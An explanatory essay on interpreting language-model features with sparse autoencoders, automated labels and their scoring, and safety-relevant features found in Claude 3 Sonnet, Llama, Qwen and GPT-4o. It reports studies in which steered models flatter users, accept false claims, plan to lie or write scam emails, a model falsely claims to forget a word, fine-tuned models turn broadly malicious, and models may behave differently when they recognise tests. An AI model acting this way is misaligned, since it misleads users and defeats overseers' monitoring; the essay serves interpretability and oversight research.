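# Explaining the Safety-Relevant Features of Language Models to People

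## Features, automated explanations and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Safety is a large part of the reason for this research, because a model can give harmless-looking answers while its internal numbers indicate that it is being tested or that an answer is false. Someone who could interpret those numbers would have evidence that the answers don't provide.

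Researchers usually interpret a language model through its *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as representing one pattern or concept. A single model can yield millions of features, far more than people can inspect, so researchers have other language models describe them. Such a description is called an *automated explanation*, or a *label* if it is short. A label can help a model predict when the feature is active, help a person understand the feature, or help that person oversee the model. Oversight is the reason researchers want labels, but most published scores measure only prediction. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that tests with people are comparatively rare.

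### Why single neurons are hard to read

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called *activations*. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. A *neuron* is one entry of a similar vector inside a layer, and it fires when its value is above zero.

Most neurons are hard to label because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes neurons with a single meaning in the same layer as polysemantic ones, and suggests that a network's most important or most frequent concepts may have dedicated neurons.

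The leading explanation for the mixed neurons is *superposition*. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A model can therefore store each concept as a direction across many neurons and hold more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this helps only when concepts are rare, because concepts seldom interfere if few are present at once. Since each neuron takes part in many directions, it looks like a jumble of concepts when examined on its own.

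A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It first computes the feature activations

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and then rebuilds the original vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is longer than $x$, often many times longer, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. The entry $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the current token. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $f_j$ below, is that feature's direction, so the second formula amounts to $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j f_j$. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise

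$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared error punishes a bad copy. The other term adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each token and makes the copy worse. (Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.)

One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found this way fires almost only on apostrophes. The dimension of the original vector that best tracks apostrophes is much less specific to them, and carries different information at different activation strengths.

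The loss rewards reconstructing activations from a few features, though, without reference to human concepts, so someone has to check whether a particular feature has a meaning that people can state. The dictionary isn't unique either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data learned different features when only the random starting point changed.

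### The first automated explanations

The method of having one model label the insides of another at scale goes back to OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Later work on SAE features has mostly kept their three steps:

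1. Run the model under study over a large body of text, record the activations, and pick out the texts on which the neuron or feature is most active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the work, give the numbers: 50,000 texts, of which the explainer saw the top 20.
2. Show those texts and their activations to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
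3. Give the description, without the activations, to another model, the *scorer*, together with further texts. Compare its predictions with the real activations.

The result is a *one-pass explanation*. The explainer sees one fixed set of examples, writes once, and never tests its guess on anything new.

In OpenAI's version, the scorer simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token. The *simulation score* is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, which took too much computation to run routinely. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside the running model and measured how much the model's output changed.

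The scores were low, averaging 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, according to Atkinson and Feucht. According to OpenAI's post on the method, over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of those are not very interesting. The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. When Cunningham and colleagues applied the same scoring to SAE features, the features averaged clearly higher than neurons in the early layers, though the advantage had almost gone by the last layer. Scores for individual labels still varied a lot. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label.

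A high simulation score also proves less than it seems to. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that OpenAI computed each score on ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong. But the error shows up only if one of the five random texts happens to contain "2001", and if one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The label will almost always get a perfect score. (When Huang and colleagues tested top-scoring labels on texts built to expose such errors, many failed.)

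### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2024 to treat the label as a classifier that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It matches every activating text but also many others, so it has high *recall* and low *precision*. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't", which gives it high precision but low recall.

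In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a full pipeline and released it as a software library named Delphi. It collects feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Delphi offers several scores, and two matter most for what follows.

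For the *detection score*, the scorer reads the label and a shuffled batch of five texts and predicts whether each text activates the feature (1) or not (0). For the *fuzzing score*, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the activating ones. EleutherAI made the incorrect examples by marking random other tokens in activating texts. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, so guessing scores about 0.5. They drew the activating texts equally from each tenth of the feature's activation range. On features of Gemma 2 9b, an open Google model, the median label scored 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

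The two scores reveal different mistakes. One Gemma feature's label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the label. But almost every English sentence has such a verb, so the label did not help the scorer pick out the sentences on which the feature fires.

### A worked example

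Suppose a feature is active whenever someone withholds information from someone else, and most active when the stakes are criminal. The explainer receives only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and writes the label "lying to investigators or destroying evidence". The scorer then receives that label and ten sentences.

| Sentence | Real activation | Scorer's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
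| The accountant shredded the invoices before the auditors came. | 9.1 | active | yes |
| She told the detective she had been at home, which was false. | 8.4 | active | yes |
| He wiped the logs so that the inspector would find nothing. | 7.7 | active | yes |
| We kept the party secret until Dana walked in. | 2.0 | not active | no |
| The doctor did not mention the second scan to the family. | 1.2 | not active | no |
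| The auditors arrived on Tuesday and asked for the invoices. | 0 | not active | yes |
| The detective finished his coffee and drove home. | 0 | not active | yes |
| The court convicted the broker of perjury in 2011. | 0 | active | no |
| Rain fell in the valley for most of May. | 0 | not active | yes |
| Add the flour slowly and keep stirring. | 0 | not active | yes |

Seven of the ten answers are correct, so the detection score is 0.70. Precision is 3/4, because the scorer labeled four sentences active and was right about three. Recall is 3/5, because the scorer found three of the five active sentences.

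That 0.70 is an average over two quite different situations. Without the two weakly activating sentences, the scorer finds all three activating texts and rejects four of the five that don't activate the feature. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is then 0.90. With only the weak sentences as activating texts, the scorer finds neither, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. A tester who used only strong activations would report an excellent label, but its readers wouldn't learn that the feature also covers a doctor's silence, which is probably closer to what a chatbot would do than shredding invoices is. A broader label, "someone keeping information from someone else", would let the scorer find both weak sentences. The score over the full range would then be 0.90, even if the scorer still wrongly accepted the perjury sentence.

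Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature that also behaves this way. The explainer first labelled it using the texts that activated it most strongly. That label was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.74 on detection. When the explainer received examples from the whole activation range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93.

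But showing the explainer weaker examples can make a label worse. For another feature, the explainer saw examples from the full range of activations and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which had a detection score of 0.54. When it saw only the strongest examples, it wrote that the feature concerned food, often leftovers, and that label scored 0.89. EleutherAI suspects that weak activations are often less related to the feature's main concept. So when a label fails on weak activations, the label may be too narrow or the activations may be partly noise, and we can't tell which from the score.

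### How far to trust the scores

Detection and fuzzing became popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70b costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against at least $3,600 for simulation. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. People saw a label next to a text and rated the fit on a four-point scale. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This is some evidence that the scoring methods don't give high scores to meaningless labels. But the raters only judged whether a label suited a text and did not have to predict anything about the model, so their ratings are little evidence of whether they understood the feature.

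More recent evidence from Van der Ben and colleagues is less reassuring about how stable these scores are. They kept the features fixed and varied the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the label. They then measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that the score depends on the feature alone, and they call anything under 0.5 poor. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its value was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other when only the wording of the label changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a fresh draw of examples. Fuzzing was poor throughout, even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

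Average scores over many features hardly changed between draws, so the problem is easy to miss. But the ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. This matters a lot for safety work, which usually concerns a few particular features rather than the average over a dictionary.

Fuzzing's good agreement with human raters is hard to reconcile with its instability here. The two groups used different models, scorers and features, and nobody seems to have repeated the human comparison under varied conditions. Until someone does, one fuzzing score for one feature is weak evidence. Scores from different papers should also be compared carefully, even when they share a name. Van der Ben and colleagues computed detection scores using top-activating texts and random ones, and that choice alone would hide the main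 defect of the label in the invented example above.

### Steering, and features that only make sense by their effects

All the scores so far compare a label with the text that activates a feature. *Steering* tests what the feature does. The researcher raises or lowers the feature's activation artificially while the model runs, and observes the change in output. In the notation above, moving feature $j$ from its natural activation $z_j$ to a chosen value $\bar{z}_j$ means replacing the model's activation vector with

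$$x' = x + (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,f_j$$

and letting the later layers continue from there. Setting $\bar{z}_j$ to zero removes the feature. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, as one would expect of a feature that helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

Some features, called *output-centric* features, are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. In an example from EleutherAI, a feature in a Pythia model activated on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer could not find a pattern in them. Multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores showed that the feature promotes "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that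 makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the label based on its activating text scored only 0.6 on detection.

For features like these they proposed an intervention score. The model writes some text with steering and some without, and a scorer model judges how much more probable the label becomes after reading the steered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

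Comparisons are fair only at equal steering strength, because strong enough steering makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to label. Across the features tested, intervention scores and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation, so features that were harder to describe from their activating text tended to be slightly easier to describe from their effects.

### What makes a feature relevant to safety

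People call a feature safety-relevant on three grounds, which differ so much that the term means little unless the writer specifies which one applies. The invented concealment feature can illustrate all three.

A feature is relevant *by topic* if it responds to text about a danger. For example, a feature for concealment fires when the model reads a novel about an embezzler. This shows that the model can recognise concealment, but does not show whether the model conceals anything itself.

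A feature is relevant *by correlation* if it is active when the model behaves dangerously. To establish this for withholding information, for example, someone has to compare records of the model withholding information with records of it being candid, and find that the feature is more active when the model withholds. A monitor could use such a feature to flag possible danger. The feature might still be a by-product of the behaviour, or reflect something that tends to accompany it, such as a conversation about money.

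A feature is relevant *by causal effect* if changing it changes the behaviour, for instance if lowering the feature makes the model more forthcoming. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between a concept that a model *encodes* and one that it *uses*. To test for use, they take a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace a neuron's activation with the one it had on a prompt with a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, editing the neuron won't control the model's answers about years, even if "years" describes the neuron's activity well.

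Steering a feature far above its natural range is limited evidence of what the feature does, because it may produce behaviour that the feature never produces in ordinary use. If the model is already misbehaving and removing a feature stops the misbehaviour, that is better evidence that the feature was contributing.

### Why a feature may look opaque

Many features get no useful label. A feature can look opaque for at least three reasons, the simplest being that it has no single meaning. SAEs reduce polysemanticity but don't eliminate it, and a feature that responds to three unrelated patterns has no short, true description, though someone could still list the patterns.

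Another is that *the explainer was given poor evidence*. The food feature looked meaningless from one sample of texts and obvious from another. Delphi's 32-token excerpts will tend to miss features that depend on text several paragraphs back, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, and no collection of activating texts would have shown clearly that the Pythia feature promotes female pronouns. In such cases, the feature may be simple even though its label is bad. More or different evidence should help. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations using the neuron's activations on them.

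A label can also fail because *the reader lacks the concept*. OpenAI's post raises the possibility that neurons represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. Every label for such a feature could fail even if the feature is perfectly consistent. In mild cases, people can learn the concept. For example, most people won't understand a feature for a point of tax law until somebody teaches them the law. In the strong case, the feature represents an alien concept, which plays a causal role in the model's computation but which people could never come to understand.

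A low detection score fits all three reasons equally well. Reading it as a sign of something strange in the model is hard to justify until someone has shown the explainer better evidence and checked whether the feature is several patterns at once.

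## Safety-related features found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model the company had released in March. They extracted millions of features, including some for lying, flattery, insecure code and biological weapons, and produced the first large catalogue of safety-related features. The model is now obsolete and the search was largely manual. Two papers from 2026 better show how well the approach holds up and what a more systematic search can find.

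### Three dictionaries

The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, including 65% of those in the largest SAE, which left it with about 12 million working features.

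Even the largest dictionary, with twelve million working features, missed many concepts. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. The team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. (A model can still represent such a concept through a combination of features, such as "large non-capital city" plus "in New York state" for New York City.) This is a problem for safety work because some of the most worrying concepts are probably rare in ordinary text. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations between a user and an assistant. Failing to find a feature for some danger is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

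Dictionary size also affects how finely a concept is split into features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Templeton and colleagues warn that results about dishonesty might likewise depend on how a dictionary groups finer concepts.

### Searching by concept

Nobody could read through millions of features, so the team usually started from a concept and looked for features to match. They gave Claude a prompt about the concept, listed the most active features, and skimmed their automated labels. The top features often reflected punctuation or particular words. To filter these out, the team kept only features that were active on all of several prompts, and often dropped any that were also active on contrasting prompts. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find features related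 to insecure code, the team trained a simple classifier to separate secure from vulnerable code using feature activations.

These searches find features that are relevant by topic. *Attribution*, another of their methods, looks for effects instead. It estimates how much feature $j$ contributes to the model's preference for one next token, $A$, over another, $B$:

$$\text{attribution}_j = z_j \; f_j \cdot \nabla_x\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

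Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the model's scores for the two tokens, and the other symbols are as in the steering formula. The result approximates the effect of setting the feature to zero. When Claude refused a request for instructions to make methamphetamine, the feature with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on text about drugs, violence and credit-card theft. This is only approximate evidence that the feature has a causal effect at its natural strength.

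Ranking features by attribution can give quite different results from ranking them by activation. On a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a reason not to assume that the most active features are the ones that matter to the answer.

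### How they judged the explanations

The team checked the labels of four features chosen because their meaning seemed obvious, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always fitted the description, and weak ones fitted less well. In a broader check, 100 random features got better simulation scores on average than 100 random neurons.

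The ratings measure *specificity*, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The team had more difficulty measuring *sensitivity*, or whether the feature is active when the concept is present. A monitor for deception would need both, because one with low sensitivity would miss cases. For the safety features, the main evidence is steering and a handful of the twenty texts that activate each feature most strongly. As with the invented concealment feature, such texts can make a label look right without showing what activates the feature more weakly.

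### The main groups

In the steering experiments, the team set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation in the SAE's training data. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | What activates the example feature | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities in code | At 5×, Claude wrote C code that overflowed a buffer and never freed its memory |
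| Bias | Discussions of professions dominated by men or women | At 5×, it completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and then discussed the stereotype |
| Sycophancy | Extravagant praise | At 5×, it flattered the user and accepted a false claim |
| Deception and power-seeking | Secrecy and discretion | At 5×, it planned in its private notes to lie to the user |
| Dangerous knowledge | Scam emails | At 10×, it wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, a kind of request it otherwise refused |

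The labels in the deception and power-seeking group can sound more alarming than the texts that activate the features. One feature is labeled "treacherous turns", which in AI safety refers to an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The activating texts shown in the paper describe a company that fills its platform with ads once it dominates the market, a prosecutor who goes back on a deal, and similar human betrayals. A feature for "biding time" activates on lines about waiting for revenge. Both features are relevant to safety by topic, but these texts give no reason to think that either is active when Claude has plans of its own. Later tests on other models found features with deception labels that did not activate while the model lied.

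### Two features in detail

The *sycophantic praise* feature is most active on flattery of the powerful. The texts that activate it most include a toast to the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero" and a servant telling his master that his wisdom is unquestionable. The team tested steering with a prompt in which a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Claude replied that the saying dated to at least the 1800s and added some kind words about it. With the feature set to five times its maximum activation, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user an "unmatched genius".

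The steered answer also left out the correction, and this omission is the part of sycophancy that could mislead someone. So the feature can cause sycophancy when it is set to a strength well beyond anything in the training data. The experiment doesn't show whether the feature also correlates with sycophancy. A courtier praising an emperor isn't much like a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistaken tax return, and the feature may not be active in the second case.

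The team tested their explanation of the *code error* feature more carefully, by trying to disprove it. They first saw the feature fire on a Python function in which someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". To check whether it was specific to Python typos, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, and it fired again. To check whether it responded to typos in general, they tried "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, and it didn't fire. It also fired on code without typos that contained division by zero or invalid inputs. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code, though probably not all of them. This was an iterative explanation carried out by people, although the team didn't call it that.

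Steering in both directions supported the interpretation that the feature represents code errors. With the feature at three times its maximum activation, Claude responded to correct code by inventing an error message. At minus five times the maximum, Claude ignored the misspelling in the code and gave the output that the correct function would produce. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function without the bug, although this depended on the exact prompt. These are good results, but an SAE feature never has a negative activation in ordinary use, so setting it to zero would be a more natural test of what it contributes.

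### A case of actual untruth

One experiment comes closer to what an overseer would want. The team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, though it can't, because the word stays in the text it is processing. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

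Here, the conflict feature was active while Claude gave a false answer, yet raising it made Claude more truthful. This shows a causal effect, but in an odd direction and on only one prompt. Someone monitoring the model might treat the feature as a warning sign, while someone steering the model would want more of it. A reader can't tell from the label "internal conflicts and dilemmas" which of these to do.

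### What the authors did and didn't claim

Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these features. A model can represent lying, or be capable of it, without lying to anyone. Claude's training text includes many descriptions of traitors, flatterers and killer robots, so features for them are to be expected. They also say they have not shown that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

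The researchers were more interested in when the features are active, such as during jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also asked whether features could show that further training had made a model worse. Later researchers studied this by comparing models before and after such training.

The features that activate when Claude is asked about itself also need to be interpreted cautiously. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, confinement and AI that escapes human control. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature for harmful AI could simply help Claude explain that it has been trained to be harmless.

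Anthropic was less restrained with customers. *Unlocking AI understanding*, its undated brochure for businesses, describes hypothetical techniques that would warn when a model is being deceptive. The brochure's demonstration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version available for 24 hours in which the bridge feature was so strong that Claude brought up the bridge in almost every answer. This is a memorable example of steering, but it doesn't show whether a feature would detect a lie.

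### A stress test on an open model

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) had no access to Claude's internals, so in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* they tried to reproduce the results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used public SAEs for all 32 of its layers, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations. It fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos without steering and about coffee with it. Some of the more abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning, also behaved as their labels suggested.

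Other labels were misleading. A layer-29 feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues lowered this feature on a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure of a photograph. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

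When features had similar labels, the labels were little help in choosing between them. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, and the team wrote ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five lists activated their intended feature more than the other four features. Across the whole model, three features had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and had different effects when steered.

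Steering was also fragile. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Raising a feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar began to break down at 8. Raising a feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength tested.

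This evidence is limited because Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, so we can't work out what share of features fail. Their model and dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's, and they study everyday concepts rather than deception. They also fixed the random seed when generating text, so a small nudge between two nearly equal options could explain a switch from baseball to soccer, rather than anything about the tennis feature. The coffin result is harder to dismiss because the activations and the steering both suggest that the feature tracks the letters.

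The main problem for oversight is that an overseer can't see these failures from a feature's label. A feature labelled "deception" could have the same defect as the one for "coff". Before relying on it, an overseer would need to test it on new texts and steer with it at several strengths. Ronge and colleagues argue that safety work should focus less on what features represent and more on reliably predicting and controlling outputs. They compare this to medicine, where regulators can approve a drug on good trial evidence without a complete account of how it works. But a model, unlike a drug, might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, so evidence from inside the model would still be useful.

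### A systematic search

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced hand-picked prompts with a procedure for finding safety features in bulk. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and covered pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

Their first problem was choosing an SAE. Labelling every feature in every candidate would have cost too much, so they wanted a cheap way to predict which SAE would yield the most safety features. They collected queries about risky concepts and had a language model rewrite each one without the concept, changing as little else as possible. An invented example would be "Where can I buy an illegal gun?" and "Where can I buy a used bicycle?" They made 10,000 such pairs, and for each feature $k$ they calculated how often it distinguishes the two:

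$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{ik}\,(1 - D_{ik})$$

$C_{ik}$ is 1 if feature $k$ fires on the risky query in pair $i$, and $D_{ik}$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. They measure an SAE in two ways, by the average of these frequencies over all its features and by the number of features with a frequency above 0.25. The table shows the second measure for five SAEs that were trained on the same part of layer 17 but differ in how many features may be active at once.

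| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Features with frequency above 0.25 | Safety features finally explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction yielded no safety features, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant picking the worst SAE for finding them. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts make up a small part of what the model represents, and that SAEs with more active features use fewer of those features for such rare concepts.

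The quick count ranks these five SAEs in the same order as the number of safety features they yielded. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because the team also used contrasting pairs to select candidate features for labelling. A sixth SAE, trained on the vector passed between layers, does not fit the pattern. Its count was only 120, but it yielded 505 safety features, more than the first SAE in the table.

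Weng and colleagues then reduced the text that the scorer had to generate by about 55% by having it judge only whether the feature is active in each of eight segments of a text, instead of simulating every token. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token ones. Labels written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. These averages are low, and the SAE that yielded the most safety features also had the lowest average score among those that yielded any. Weng and colleagues treat labels that score above 0.2 as interpretable by people, which is a generous threshold.

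The final database has 1,758 features from five layers. The search method almost guarantees that they are relevant by topic, since it selects features that respond to a concept in the user's query. Two case studies examine whether the features are linked to the model's behaviour. In one, the team asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each. The activations of three features generally tracked how often the model identified a site as adult. OnlyFans was an exception. The model confidently identified it while the three features barely activated, so a monitor built on them would have missed it.

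In the other case study, the model refused an English request about trafficking a child but gave a harmful answer to the same request in Hindi. Several features for sexual exploitation were much weaker on the Hindi version, and one fell from 0.62 to zero. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi, but the pattern could also appear if the model represents them in Hindi through other features. Raising the missing features on the Hindi prompt and checking whether the refusal returned would help decide between the two explanations. Weng and colleagues report that steering a few features from the database changed behaviour in the expected direction, but they describe this result as preliminary and most of their evidence as correlational.

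The database doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Weng and colleagues list it as a possible extension, but their method would be difficult to apply. Researchers could easily rewrite a query to remove a mention of deception, but comparing the two versions would reveal features for the topic of deception. To find features that are active when the model deceives someone, they would need pairs in which the model's own honesty differs, which requires a model they already know to be deceptive.

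## Features that change when a model's behaviour changes

Researchers can train a model to misbehave, then compare its features before and after the training to find which ones changed along with the behaviour. Unlike a search by concept, this method does not require them to guess in advance what those features represent. In 2025, OpenAI used this approach on a model that had become malicious. Anthropic used it on a model whose behaviour had improved, and found that part of the improvement probably depended on the model recognising tests.

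### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on insecure code. (*Fine-tuning* is a short additional round of training on chosen examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding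 and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

The team measured this by giving each model 44 open-ended prompts and having GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

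Wang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect the training strengthened something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

### From 2.1 million features to ten

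The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which is the version that exists before any chat training. For each feature $j$, they calculated how much its average activation changed with fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[z_j]$$

The averages are over the tokens of the test conversations. The team ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 has the tenth-largest increase.

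A large increase shows only a correlation, so they next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the same multiple of the feature's direction at every token. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, tried each at a range of strengths, and scored it at the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The final list contained the ten features with the largest effects.

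The first ranking saves computation. Steering with every feature and grading one answer per prompt would take over 92 million answers, while steering with only the top 1,000 takes 44,000. People can then study the final ten closely.

Feature #10, which the team named "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Several others concern sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Some have labels, such as "first person narrative", that a search for dangerous topics would miss. All ten are relevant to safety because they affect the model's behaviour, whatever their topics.

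### What people saw in the toxic persona feature

The web passages that most activate the feature include a secret recording from 1941 in which a German fighter pilot jokes about firing on a crowd. In another, a fan fiction character plots to trap Harry Potter into marriage. OpenAI summarises such passages as quotes from morally questionable characters. This fits most of the published examples, but one is a newspaper report about an award for sexist remarks. The highest activations often fall on unremarkable words, because the feature responds to the general character of a long passage. Fuzzing would work poorly for such a feature, since the marked tokens reveal little about it.

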